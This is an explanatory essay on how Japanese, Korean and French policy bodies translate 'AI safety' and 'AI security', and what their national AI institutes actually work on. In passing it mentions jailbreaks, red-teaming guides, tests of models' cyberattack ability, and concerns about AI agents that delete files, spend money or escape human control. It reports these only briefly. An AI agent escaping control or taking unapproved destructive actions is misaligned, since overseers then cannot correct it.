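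J-AISI does not apply this distinction consistently. In the plans at the end of the annual report, it promises to create measures for *AI anzensei*, using the native word, and nothing suggests it means only the one component. The government's 2024 innovation strategy made J-AISI the country's central institution for *AI no anzensei*, not for *AI sēfuti*. Outside the definition, officials mostly treat the words as synonyms.

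J-AISI does work on the security part of the definition. One of the secretariat's six teams, the security team, studies attack methods specific to AI systems and tries to classify security incidents. In March 2025 J-AISI published an overview of known attacks on AI systems and their effects. Its guide to red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would, has *AI sēfuti* in its title even though it is mostly about security. The guide's second edition, published the same month, adds a worked example of red teaming a system that looks up outside documents to answer questions.

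The stated aims of J-AISI and its British counterpart differ most on fairness. When the British government renamed its institute, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. J-AISI includes fairness in its definition, and Murakami's standard examples of what can go wrong include a recruitment system that marked down women's applications because it had been trained on a decade of mostly male ones. It isn't clear from the definition how much of J-AISI's effort goes into fairness.

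### "Secure" and peace of mind in the Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of international talks on generative AI that Japan proposed at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The G7 countries agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct in October 2023 and on a wider policy framework that December. The aim of the process is "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in English and *anzen, anshin de shinrai dekiru AI* (安全、安心で信頼できるAI) in Japanese. The 2025 and July 2026 editions of J-AISI's overview both use the Japanese phrase for the goal of the Friends Group, in which countries that support the process have cooperated since May 2024.

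"Safe" matches *anzen*, and "trustworthy" matches *shinrai dekiru*, which means that people can rely on something. But "secure" corresponds to *anshin*, the calm heart, which is a mismatch by Murakami's definitions. An English-speaking engineer who reads that AI should be secure will think of defences against intruders, while a Japanese reader learns that people should be able to use AI without worrying. People may feel at ease with a chatbot that any competent hacker could take over, and they may distrust one that is well defended.

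Translating *anzen, anshin* as "safe and secure" is defensible. English "secure" comes from a Latin word for being free from care, and "feeling secure" still has that meaning, so *anshin* matches an old sense of the word. *Anzen, anshin* is also a stock phrase in Japanese public life, as "safe and secure" is in English. The translation therefore sounds as natural as the original, which may be all that anyone wanted in a statement of broad goals.

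The two editions of J-AISI's annual report suggest that the stock phrase is the cause. The first sentence about the institute's purpose has *anzen, anshin de shinrai dekiru AI* in Japanese and "safe, secure, and reliable AI" in English. Later, in a passage on data quality, *anshin* appears by itself and is translated as "with confidence", which is much closer to its meaning. So the translators knew what *anshin* means, and chose "secure" when it was part of the pair.

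The word "secure" can mislead English readers when "security" in the strict sense appears nearby. J-AISI's definition of AI safety, which includes a clause about attacks from outside, comes a few lines after the goal of "safe, secure, and reliable AI". English readers will naturally connect "secure" with "security" and take the clause as an explanation of that goal. Japanese readers have no reason to make this connection, because the Japanese text uses *anshin* for "secure" and *sekyuriti* for "security".

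The English also loses the distinction between another pair of phrases. J-AISI held an international forum with the Cabinet Office in Hiroshima in January 2026, and describes the forum's subject as improving AI's *anzensei*, *sekyuriti* and *shinraisei*. The English edition has "safety, security, and reliability", which is almost the same trio as "safe, secure, and reliable", although the middle word in Japanese is different in each case. Someone reading only the English can't tell which middle word refers to a calm heart and which refers to protection against hackers. The first page of the English edition advises readers to refer to the original text for accuracy.

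In one case, a heading implies more in English than in Japanese. The 2024 innovation strategy has a heading *AI no anzen, anshin no kakuho*, roughly "making sure that AI is safe and that people feel at ease with it". J-AISI (2025) translates this in its English overview as "Ensuring AI safety and security". The examples under the heading are governance, the study of safety, measures against false information, and intellectual property. Deliberate disinformation does involve someone who means harm, but none of the examples is about protecting an AI system from attack. They fit *anshin* quite well, since they are things that might worry the public, but they would be a strange list of security measures.

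### Looking for a definition and a word

J-AISI has held meetings to work out what "AI security" is. It writes in the annual report that the term, *AI sekyuriti*, still has no fixed definition, and that it wants experts from industry, government and universities to help establish what AI security means in practice. The first meeting was in February 2025, followed by others that July and October and in January 2026. Eleven IT industry associations have taken part since the second meeting.

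The meetings covered three subjects: making AI systems more robust against cyberattacks, understanding the weaknesses of social systems that contain AI and the new threats to them, and finding ways to assess those weaknesses. The first is AI security as Otsuka defines it. The other two are broader, because a hospital that depends on AI, for example, may have weaknesses that have nothing to do with an attacker.

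The first meeting took place in the same month as the British renaming, but J-AISI does not link the two, and the timing alone is not a good reason to assume that one caused the other. English-speaking specialists also disagree about what AI security includes, especially about misuse, and that disagreement carried over into Japanese with the borrowed term. The meetings therefore do not show that Japanese lacks vocabulary.

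A slide from 29 October 2025 is the clearer sign of a gap in the vocabulary. Satoshi Sekine, a language-technology researcher at the National Institute of Informatics who also works with J-AISI, was recruiting volunteers for a project to build shared tests for Japanese AI models. In *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い* (2025) ("Introduction and Invitation"), he describes the project's scope as the "Safety & Security" of generative AI in general, with "Safety & Security" written in English letters. Underneath, he asks for a suitable Japanese term and says he will use "S&S" for that day.

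In the line above the appeal, Sekine writes that users should be able to use generative AI *anshin anzen ni*, which reverses the halves of the stock phrase used in the Hiroshima AI Process. This Japanese specialist evidently did not consider the phrase a good enough translation of "safety and security", since he had just used it and still asked for one.

Sekine's draft list of topics shows why he wanted a term for the whole field. Of its eight main categories, *anzensei* is the first, and contains bias and hate, risks from conversations with AI, leaks of information, misuse for illegal or unethical purposes, and false information. *Sekyuritī* is the fourth. Jailbreaks, in which a user words prompts to get around a model's restrictions, have a separate category. Leaks of information would count as a security problem under ISO/IEC 27000 because they destroy confidentiality, and many people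 would also call jailbreaks a security problem. The categories are a way of dividing work among volunteers, so it would be unfair to read them as a theory, but they do not follow the English distinction between safety and security.

By May 2026 the project had a new title. Sekine's *JAI-Trust 日本の生成AIの安全性とセキュリティーのベンチマーク構築プロジェクト* (2026) presents it as a project to build benchmarks for the *anzensei to sekyuritī* of Japan's generative AI. The October title had only the native word *anzensei*, and the new one adds the loanword *sekyuritī*. This may be the answer to Sekine's appeal, although he does not say so. If it is, nobody found a single Japanese term, and the project used two words, as English does. The short name, JAI-Trust, contains neither word. According to Akinai, nearly 500 people attended the launch in person or online.

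### More security work under the same name

The Japanese government has put more weight on security since late 2025 without changing the institute's name. Daichi Saito, an official in the Cabinet Office's AI policy section, reproduces instructions that the prime minister gave on 19 December 2025. The prime minister began by stating that AI bears directly on industrial competitiveness and *anzen hoshō*. The second instruction was to strengthen J-AISI drastically, because unease about the *anzensei* of AI was growing, and to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's. Two ministers were to gather people from every ministry, from industry and from universities, and to take every possible measure on *AI sekyuriti*.

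In that one instruction, the prime minister moved from public unease about safety to a demand for security, and assigned the work to an institute named for *sēfuti*. Ten months earlier, Britain had renamed its own institute to mark a similar shift from safety to security. The prime minister cited the British institute's size as a model but did not mention its new name.

Four days later the cabinet adopted an AI plan whose more modest first step was to double the institute's staff at once. J-AISI had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with about 200 in Britain and 60 at the American centre. Doubling would bring it level with the American centre but leave it far short of the prime minister's target. Neither figure will be easy to reach, because J-AISI complains in its annual report of a shortage of AI specialists and says civil service rules limit what it can offer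 people.

The British government would class much of the work the institute plans for its extra staff as security. The institute intends to build its own testing facilities to assess how people might misuse the most advanced models. It also wants to collect information on AI incidents and share it with other parts of government, as part of a response to cyberattacks that use AI. Some of this work has begun. Akinai links to a report on a J-AISI study of how well AI models write code for cyberattacks, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22.

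J-AISI's documents show little sign of the foreign renamings. Its 2025 overview records them in the entries for Britain and the United States, with the new names in English letters. But in May 2026 Murakami's slides still described one of J-AISI's tasks as cooperation with bodies such as "the AI Safety Institutes" of Britain and America, although both institutes had been renamed by then. The annual report refers to *Eikoku AISI*, "the UK AISI", an abbreviation that fits both the old name and the new one. For the forum in Hiroshima, J-AISI used both words, referring to other countries' "AI *anzensei*/*sekyuriti*" bodies.

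The old name was still in use on 8 and 9 October 2026, when J-AISI and its Korean counterpart held their first joint technical workshop, with about 30 researchers and engineers. One of the subjects on the second day was *AI sekyuriti*.

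## Korea: anjeon, anbo, boan and an institute named for anjeon

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, nine months after Japan opened its own. The Korean name, *Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso* (인공지능안전연구소), means "artificial intelligence safety research institute". It uses the ordinary Korean words for "safety" and "institute", whereas Japan had borrowed both from English.

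### The words

| Word | Script | Chinese characters | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *anjeon* | 안전 | 安全 | safety |
| *anjeon bojang* | 안전보장 | 安全保障 | security of a state, mostly in formal names |
| *anbo* | 안보 | 安保 | national security |
| *boan* | 보안 | 保安 | security of information, computers and buildings |

*Anbo* is short for *anjeon bojang*, "guarantee of safety", and takes the first syllable of each word. *Boan* has the same two syllables and Chinese characters in reverse order, but it is used mostly for guarding and IT, while *anbo* is used mostly for diplomacy and defense. An airport security check is *boan geomsaek*, and information security is *jeongbo boan*. Korean therefore has its own everyday noun for protection against intruders, which Japanese lacks. The Japanese word with the same characters, *hoan*, is not used that way for computers.

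Korean officials routinely choose among these words. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which deals with disasters, is *Haengjeong Anjeonbu*. The Office of National Security, which advises the president, is *Gukga Anbosil*. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Act (*Hanggong Anjeonbeop*) covers matters such as whether aircraft are fit to fly, while the Aviation Security Act (*Hanggong Boanbeop*) covers screening and hijacking. The second law used to have both *anjeon* and *boan* in its title.

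In some places Korean makes more distinctions than English. "National security" is *anbo* in the name of the president's national security office, *anjeon bojang* in the National Security Council (*Gukga Anjeon Bojang Hoeui*), and *boan* in the National Security Act (*Gukga Boanbeop*), a 1948 law that governments have used against supporters of North Korea. As the Act's name shows, *boan* isn't used only for computers and buildings. The choice of word in each name is a matter of custom, and a foreigner could not work it out from definitions.

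### Does Korean lack the distinction?

The rough test of two fixed phrases misleadingly classes Korean as a one-word language. *Anjeon* appears in both *anjeon gijun* (safety standard) and *Anjeon Bojang Isahoe* (UN Security Council), but the test can't detect a second word that neither phrase uses.

Specialists distinguish the nouns for safety and security. *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and Scope of AI Safety"), by Yoo Jae-heung, Noh Jae-won and Cho Ji-yeon, two of whom work at the institute, lists *anjeonseong* and *boanseong* as separate terms. The ending *-seong* makes each word the name of a property. The paper's definition of *anjeonseong* matches the definition of safety in ISO/IEC Guide 51. It defines *boanseong*, following another international standard, as how well a product or system protects data, so that people and other systems get only the access they are authorised to have.

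The claim is closer to the truth for adjectives. Korean forms *anjeonhan*, "safe", from *anjeon*, but has no everyday adjective from *boan*, so *anjeonhan* often also translates "secure". In 2023 the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States and other countries published guidelines for "secure AI system development". The title of the Korean version, *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침*, uses *anjeonhan*, so a Korean reader could easily expect advice on preventing accidents. A few lines later, the translators use *boan* in the names of the British and American agencies, so they evidently knew the word, but it didn't fit the grammar of the title.

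The Korean government does the same in its national AI plan of February 2026, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* ("Korea AI Action Plan"). It promises AI infrastructure that is *anjeonhago ganggeonhan*, and adds the English "Secure&Resilient" in brackets. Without the English, most translators would probably have written "safe and robust".

As a noun, *anjeon* can also include security. From 1981 to 1999 South Korea's intelligence service was called the Agency for National Security Planning, in Korean *Gukga Anjeon Gihoekbu*, where *anjeon* means security. The nuclear regulator is the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission in English, but its Korean name, *Wonjaryeok Anjeon Wiwonhoe*, has only *anjeon*. Korean has separate nouns for safety and security, but *anjeon* can cover both when there is no need to contrast them.

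In its action plan, the government distinguishes *boan* from *anjeon* in a passage on robots and self-driving vehicles, where it warns of new *boan* risks that threaten even people's bodily *anjeon*. Here *boan* refers to the cause, an attacker getting into the machine, and *anjeon* to the victim's physical safety.

Misuse is no easier to classify with three words than with one. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or voices, come under all three. Yoo, Noh and Cho include deepfake pornography and voice scams among the malicious uses that a broad concept of AI *anjeon* has to cover. Jin Seung-heon and Kim Soo-hyung (2024), who work at the research body that hosts the institute, describe deepfake sex crimes and AI phishing as new *boan* threats. In the action plan's chapter on *boan*, the government promises to help small companies recover from deepfake attacks, and in the chapter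 on *anbo* it gives the intelligence service the job of improving deepfake detection.

### The institute and its work

The government formally announced its plan for an institute in May 2024, at the AI summit it co-hosted with Britain in Seoul. In a report from that year, Yoo, Noh and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes *AI anjeon yeonguso*, so Korean officials already had a Korean term for such organisations.

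The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded research body. The science minister is responsible for operating the institute, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It has three offices, one each for policy and external cooperation, evaluation, and technical research. Its English website has "AI Safety Institute" at the top of the page but also uses "AI Safety Research Institute", which is closer to the Korean.

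The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, described its work in a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장* ("Kim Myung-joo, Head of the AI Safety Institute"). The institute has tested models from a government programme to build Korean foundation models, general models that other products build on. It has also helped check AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly deployed them, and has studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. Kim wants tests in Korean as well as English, because the same model can get different safety results in the two languages.

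Some of this is security in the English sense. The institute assesses the risk that AI will carry out cyberattacks. Kim argues that testing a model on separate *boan* puzzles is no longer enough, and that testers should watch whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a goal there. He also mentions models that help people make dangerous chemicals. The British government included both subjects among its examples when it put "security" in its own institute's name.

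Most of Kim's examples in the interview are different. He worries about agents that delete files or spend money by mistake, and stresses that they can do harm even when nobody intends to misuse them. English speakers usually mean this kind of harm when they talk about safety. He also mentions models that get teenagers addicted and candidates who use AI glasses to cheat in the national university entrance exam. Yeon Ji-an (2026) reports in *몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까* ("How Many Must Die to Make the News?") on a lecture Kim gave that September. It covered a mass shooting whose perpetrators had consulted ChatGPT, delusions that AI can reinforce, and a British grading model that favoured pupils from private schools. The grading model is a case of bias, which the British institute no longer focuses on.

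Security could be a larger share of the institute's work than it appears from the director's examples, which are a poor measure of how his staff spend their time. Kim says realistic cyberattack tests need more computing power and money because they take longer and have to run repeatedly. The institute has also asked the government for a test site, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could try out risky systems without a problem spreading.

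The institute has no power to license AI products or stop their release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do. It also can't require access to a model before release, and Kim considers gaining that access one of his main unsolved problems.

### A name in the statute book

Unlike the Japanese institute, the Korean one is named in an AI law. South Korea's Framework Act on AI became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later. The heading of Article 12 is *Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso*, translated as "AI Safety Institute" in the bilingual table of contents on the Korean government's site for translated laws (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The headings of Articles 30 and 32, on certification and on the duty to ensure safety, use *anjeonseong*. No article heading contains *boan* or *anbo*.

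The translators seem to have taken the institute's English name from existing usage instead of translating the Korean. They render *yeonguso* as "research institutes" in Article 22-2 of the same law, which is about AI research institutes in general, but as "Institute" in Article 12. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the law independently. In the introduction to its version, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), it calls the body "an AI safety research institute".

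The Korean institute's legal name is set by statute, so it is harder to change than the British one, which Kyle replaced by announcement. A Korean minister who wanted to change it would need the National Assembly to amend Article 12, which would mean publishing a bill, giving reasons and winning a vote.

But this is a small obstacle, because the Assembly amends the Act often. Article 7 of the original law set up a "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). By January 2026, the article called it the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy". The English name had changed almost completely, though the Korean name had gained only one word, *jeollyak* (strategy). Another amendment, on data for training AI, passed in October 2026, as Lee Kyung-tae reports in *AI기본법 개정안 통과* ("Amendment to AI Framework Act Passes"). If the government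 wanted to rename the institute, it could probably add the change to another bill within months.

The English name would be even easier to change, since only the Korean text has legal force. The government could call the institute the "AI Security Institute" abroad and leave Article 12 as it is. The nuclear regulator is a partial precedent, as its English name includes "Safety and Security" while its Korean name has only *anjeon*. Unlike the Japanese loanword *sēfuti*, *anjeon* is broad enough to fit either English name.

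### Separate work on boan and anbo

Nobody prominent in Korea seems to have called for renaming the institute since Britain renamed its own in February 2025. In December 2025, when the international network of such institutes was dropping "safety" from its title, the head of the Korean institute said the network mainly wanted to realign its priorities with rapid changes in AI (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). He was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan" at the time, so he evidently saw no need to drop the word in Korea. Korean newspapers still used the *anjeon* name in the autumn of 2026. *한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* ("A Visit to Korea's 'AI Safety Testing Ground'"), Jeong Hyeon-jeong's (2026) report on her visit to the institute, described its job as building a national system for evaluating AI *anjeon*.

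The government has put new security work outside the institute. On 28 March 2025, six weeks after the British renaming, the Office of National Security brought together officials from seven agencies in a consultative group. The agencies included the ministries of defence and science and the National Intelligence Service, which runs the group's secretariat. The institute was not among them, although its ministry was. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025) describes the group's subject as security threats from AI, in particular through "potential misuse or loss of control of AI systems". In English, loss of control would normally be called a safety problem.

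The government's action plan of February 2026 has separate chapters on *boan* and *anbo*. The science ministry is mainly responsible for AI *boan*. Its tasks include helping companies protect their systems and setting up, by the end of 2026, a centre led by the private sector to share information about threats to AI. The intelligence service is mainly responsible for AI *anbo*, including a platform to detect and block cyber threats that use AI, cooperation with foreign intelligence agencies, and preparation for AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

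The government also used the difference between the two words to limit the intelligence service's role. The service's AI *anbo* activities must centre on national security and follow the relevant laws. In AI *boan* matters that involve the private sector, it may only cooperate and give support when the responsible ministry asks. It may deal with AI systems in the public sector only where they affect national security, and it must report to the National Assembly. The plan does not explain these limits, but the service's predecessors were notorious for spying on domestic politics. In English, both *anbo* and *boan* would normally become "AI security", so a translator would have to explain the difference for the rule to make sense.

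The division is less neat for *anjeon*. In the *anbo* chapter, the government tells the intelligence service to build a red-teaming system by mid-2027 to check the *anjeonseong* and privacy of public-sector AI, which is close to the institute's work. Universities mix the words too. Soongsil University's AI safety research centre, which has *anjeonseong* in its Korean name, announced in August 2026 that its system for finding software weaknesses had reached a public leaderboard for cyber security AI. Bang Eun-joo (2026) calls the system a *boan* AI in the headline of *숭실대 AI안전성연구센터* ("Soongsil University AI Safety Research Center").

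Korean politicians have argued about which of these kinds of work needs more attention, but they have not asked the institute to change its name. The case for security grew stronger after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a software flaw that people had missed for 27 years. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential AI council, said in August 2026 that the direct connection between AI and *anbo* had become more important since then, as Choi Hyo-kyung and Ahn Se-jun (2026) report in *미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져* ("AI *Anbo* Matters More After Mythos"). The council's main practical response was a scheme for reporting and fixing software flaws. This work is *boan*. A week later the council promised to apply *boan* at every stage of AI, from development to operation, according to Park Jong-jin (2026) in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화* ("National AI Council to Apply AI *Boan* Across the Board").

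Others used the same hacking threat to argue for *anjeon*. In October 2026 Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, obtained the science ministry's figures for the 2027 budget. The government planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, and less than 30 billion won on *anjeon* and trust. Park's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (2026) ("While AI Breaches and Hacking Continue") cites both hacking and agents that escape human control as reasons to spend more on *anjeon* and trust.

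Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the Assembly also introduced nine bills to amend the Framework Act, several of which concern security. Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues want the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argue that the law has only general rules for high-impact AI and no adequate system against cyber threats. Another bill would require *boan* reviews before public bodies use AI, and a third would make companies manage both *boan* risks and malfunctions when an agent connects to outside systems. None of the proposals that Ahn Se-jun (2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From Managing High-Risk AI to Relaxing Labels") would rename the institute.

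The vocabulary may be one reason. A Korean minister who wanted to copy the British change would have to choose between *boan* and *anbo*, and neither fits well. *Boan* would suggest an institute that protects computer systems, which leaves out most of what Kim talks about. *Anbo* would suggest a branch of the intelligence service, which would be odd within a telecommunications research institute. The British government also counted fraud and child sexual abuse as security, but in Korea these are normally police matters, and the word for those is *chian*, public order. Another reason is that other bodies were already doing the security work.

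The law is developing along the same lines. The Framework Act excludes defence and *anbo*, and the presidential council decided on 6 November 2026 to pursue separate legislation for them, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* ("AI Legislation to Start with Existing Laws"). For most other AI matters, the council wants to amend the Framework Act and other existing laws before writing new ones.

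## France and Canada: sûreté, sécurité and two different English names

French has two common nouns for protection from harm, *sûreté* and *sécurité*. French speakers separate safety from security, much as English speakers do, but the meaning of each noun depends on the field. In a French nuclear power station, *sûreté* means protection against accidents, while at a French airport it means protection against hijackers and bombs.

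France and Canada both used *sécurité* in the French names of their AI institutes. In English, the French institute usually has "Security" in its name, while the Canadian one has "Safety".

### Two words that change places

Both nouns come from Latin *securitas*. The Latin word became *sûreté* over centuries of everyday speech, and scholars later borrowed it directly as *sécurité*, which is now the more general word. A seat belt is a *ceinture de sécurité*, a safety standard is a *norme de sécurité*, and the UN Security Council is the *Conseil de sécurité*. French would therefore count as a one-word language by the rough test of two fixed phrases. *Sûreté* survives mainly in law, policing and technical fields.

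French law defines both nouns for nuclear power. In Article 1 of *Loi no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (*Journal officiel de la République française*, 2006), *sûreté nucléaire* means the technical and organisational measures that prevent accidents or limit their effects, from the design of a plant to its dismantling, and during the transport of radioactive substances. *Sécurité nucléaire* is wider and consists of *sûreté nucléaire*, radiation protection, the fight against malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident.

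*Sûreté nucléaire* is close to English "nuclear safety", but *sécurité nucléaire* is broader than "nuclear security". English-speaking specialists use "nuclear security" for protection against theft and sabotage, which is roughly one of the four parts of *sécurité nucléaire*. A careful translator would have to render the French term as something like "nuclear safety and security".

Parliament widened the definition of *sûreté nucléaire* in May 2024. *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (2024) added the aim of protecting human health and the environment more generally. Read literally, this could include protecting people from the effects of sabotage. But the law left malicious acts as a separate part of *sécurité nucléaire*, so the basic division still holds.

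In aviation, *sûreté* has nearly the opposite meaning. *Rapport, analyse et transmission d'évènements sûreté* (2025), a brochure from the civil aviation safety directorate (DSAC), explains the term to airlines and airports. A *sûreté* event is one that reveals a weakness in the protection of civil aviation against "acts of unlawful interference", the industry's term for hijacking, sabotage and similar crimes. *Sécurité* is about accidents. DSAC's *Rapport annuel sur la sécurité aérienne 2025* (2025) opens by measuring the year's *sécurité* by the number of fatal accidents on scheduled flights worldwide, which was three, the same as the year before.

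Some events belong to both categories. Under a European regulation, airlines must also report *sûreté* events that affect *sécurité*, such as intrusions, bomb threats and unruly passengers. A company with a separate reporting tool for each category must report the same event twice, once for each aspect. DSAC recommends that the *sûreté* and *sécurité* specialists coordinate, or even analyse the event together.

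In the reporting software, a company marks an event as *sûreté* by entering the code SEC. The code comes from English "security", but a French reader who didn't know that could easily take it for *sécurité*, which in aviation means safety.

French shipping terms follow the same pattern as those in aviation. In December 2002 the UN's maritime agency, the IMO, adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code. The French title, given in the IMO's *Code ISPS* (2003), uses *sûreté* for "security". A French government guide for smaller ships, Direction des Affaires Maritimes' *Sûreté du navire* (2017), adds the English words in brackets to avoid confusion. *Sûreté (security)* covers terrorism and other deliberate unlawful acts against a ship, its passengers or a port. *Sécurité (safety)* covers protecting people and preventing pollution, for example when a ship springs a leak or catches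 fire.

Confusing the two nouns could be dangerous at sea. The guide repeats a rule from the international convention on safety at sea that if the requirements of *sécurité* and *sûreté* conflict, the captain must do what preserves the *sécurité* of the ship. For example, if a locked door keeps intruders off the bridge but also blocks the way out of a fire, the captain must open it. A translator who wrote "security" for *sécurité*, as is normal for the UN Security Council, would reverse the rule and tell captains to keep the door locked.

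| Field | *Sûreté* | *Sécurité* |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | preventing accidents and limiting their effects | the whole field, including *sûreté* and protection against malicious acts |
| Civil aviation | protection against hijacking, sabotage and other unlawful interference | preventing accidents |
| Shipping | protection against terrorism and other deliberate unlawful acts | protecting people from accidents and preventing pollution |
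| Computing | dependability, in the phrase *sûreté de fonctionnement* | usually protection of data and systems against attackers |

The computing row matters most for AI, and there *sécurité* usually means security. France's cyber security agency is the *Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information* (ANSSI). This sense is so well established that even documents about *sûreté* use it. In the aviation brochure, DSAC tells companies to send sensitive reports in line with their information security policy (*politique de sécurité de l'information*). The maritime guide recommends basic rules for the *sécurité* of information systems as a defence against cybercrime, which it lists as a threat to *sûreté*.

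The maritime guide is inconsistent in another way. It quotes a law on searching passengers before boarding that uses the term *palpations de sécurité* for pat-downs, although their purpose is to find weapons. The government's organisation chart mixes the nouns too. According to the Ministère de l'Écologie, du Développement durable et de l'Énergie's *Note technique du 25 février 2015 relative à la certification de sûreté* (2015), the unit for the *sûreté* of ships was part of the office for maritime *sécurité*. Evidently, *sécurité* can still be used as the general word even where specialists have given it a narrower meaning.

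A French speaker who sees *sécurité de l'IA* for the first time could therefore interpret it in at least three ways. An airline engineer might think it means preventing accidents, a network administrator might think it means keeping out hackers, and a nuclear lawyer might assume it covers everything. Replacing *sécurité* with *sûreté* would not remove the ambiguity, because the engineer and the lawyer would still interpret the term differently.

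### France names its institute

Before France had an AI institute, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a policy paper from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, called the British, American and Singaporean bodies *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*. The think tank was translating "AI Safety Institute", so it evidently meant *sûreté* roughly as nuclear engineers do. It had also used the related adjective in April 2023, writing about AI that was *sûre et digne de confiance*, "safe and trustworthy".

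Institut Montaigne complained that France was falling behind these countries and wanted a French authority to evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI. As a first step, it proposed a *Centre d'évaluation de l'IA*, to open in 2024. That name contains neither *sûreté* nor *sécurité*.

The government kept *évaluation* and added *sécurité*. On 31 January 2025 it announced the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA). Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name two weeks later, so France was not copying the British announcement.

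INESIA is closer to a partnership than to a new organisation. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), an article from the agency that promotes French universities abroad, the government brought existing bodies together without creating a new legal structure. There are four members:

- ANSSI, the cyber security agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
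- the *Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais* (LNE), a laboratory for measurement and testing;
- the *Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique* (PEReN), a team of specialists who help the state to regulate digital services.

Two other parts of government steer the institute. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and coordinates defence and security policy across ministries. The Directorate General for Enterprise is the economy ministry's department for business. The SGDSN also oversees ANSSI, one of INESIA's members.

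The members do quite different work. When the institute opened, LNE had been measuring AI for more than fifteen years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. In its account of the launch, LNE (2025) gives the institute three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Testing whether a robot works reliably has nothing to do with attackers, though securing a model may have a lot to do with them.

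### Several English names for one French one

In English, LNE calls INESIA the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security". It published this name on 10 February 2025, four days before Britain renamed its institute, so the English name was not an imitation either.

Other translations were in use at the same time. Campus France, in an article published the same day, describes the institute in four ways:

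- "a national institute to assess and secure AIs";
- "a national institute for the assessment of the security of artificial intelligence";
- a national institute "dedicated to the evaluation and safety of AI";
- a national institute "for assessing and securing artificial intelligence".

These English names are not equivalent. An institute that assesses "the security of artificial intelligence" would have little reason to measure how accurately a model translates Spanish. The French name lists *évaluation* and *sécurité* separately, so evaluation can include ordinary performance, as it does in LNE's list of missions. "Secure AIs" suggests that the staff make models harder to attack, while "evaluation and safety" suggests an institute like the one Britain had at the time.

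In the third description, "safety" comes just before a quotation about "guaranteeing national security in this field". The French word in both places would normally be *sécurité*. The translator may have wanted to distinguish the two meanings, or may have been thinking of the international declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI" mentioned earlier in the same sentence.

LNE writes that France joined the international network to promote "safety, inclusivity and trust in AI", while Campus France gives the aim as "security, inclusiveness and trust in AI". These are almost certainly different translations of one French phrase in the government's announcement. LNE used "Security" in the institute's name and "safety" for its aims, though the French word was probably *sécurité* in both.

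### Why sécurité?

Neither LNE nor Campus France explains why the government preferred *sécurité* to *sûreté*. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government policy document from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, introduces the institute as a way to create trust and doesn't discuss the word. It also calls INESIA a first in Europe, which can be true only if "Europe" means the European Union, since Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier.

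The simplest explanation is that *sécurité* is the general word and French speakers were already using it for AI safety. Brooks (2024), writing for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR in November 2024, referred to the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI as a report on *la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. A civil servant who picked *sécurité* may not have seen it as a decision.

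*Sécurité* also matched the names of the institute's parent bodies. The SGDSN has *sécurité nationale* in its name and ANSSI has *sécurité des systèmes d'information*, so *sûreté* would have looked out of place beside them. A more speculative reason is that *sûreté* might have reminded people of the nuclear regulator, the *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, when the government was about to host a summit promoting AI.

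The government's stated aims fit a broad reading of *sécurité*. It wanted to guarantee national security, which helps to explain the SGDSN's role. The economy ministry, as Campus France quotes it, also wanted tools to guarantee the *sécurité* of AI itself, so that people could use it in medicine, education, industry and information. A hospital, for example, needs protection both from hackers and from a program that misreads scans. Because *sécurité* covers both, the government did not have to say which it considered more important.

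### The same name in 2026, with national security in front

INESIA still had the same French name in December 2026. On 7 December it held a conference called *Évaluation et sécurité de l'IA*. ANSSI's account, *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, published the same day, lists four main subjects of the institute's work.

The first area is cyber security, where researchers measure how far AI models can help attack a computer system. Another is AI agents, for which ANSSI gives exactly the same description, probably by mistake. In biology and chemistry, researchers measure how much sensitive knowledge models share. They also study how models respond to competing narratives in public debate, as part of the state's work against foreign manipulation of information.

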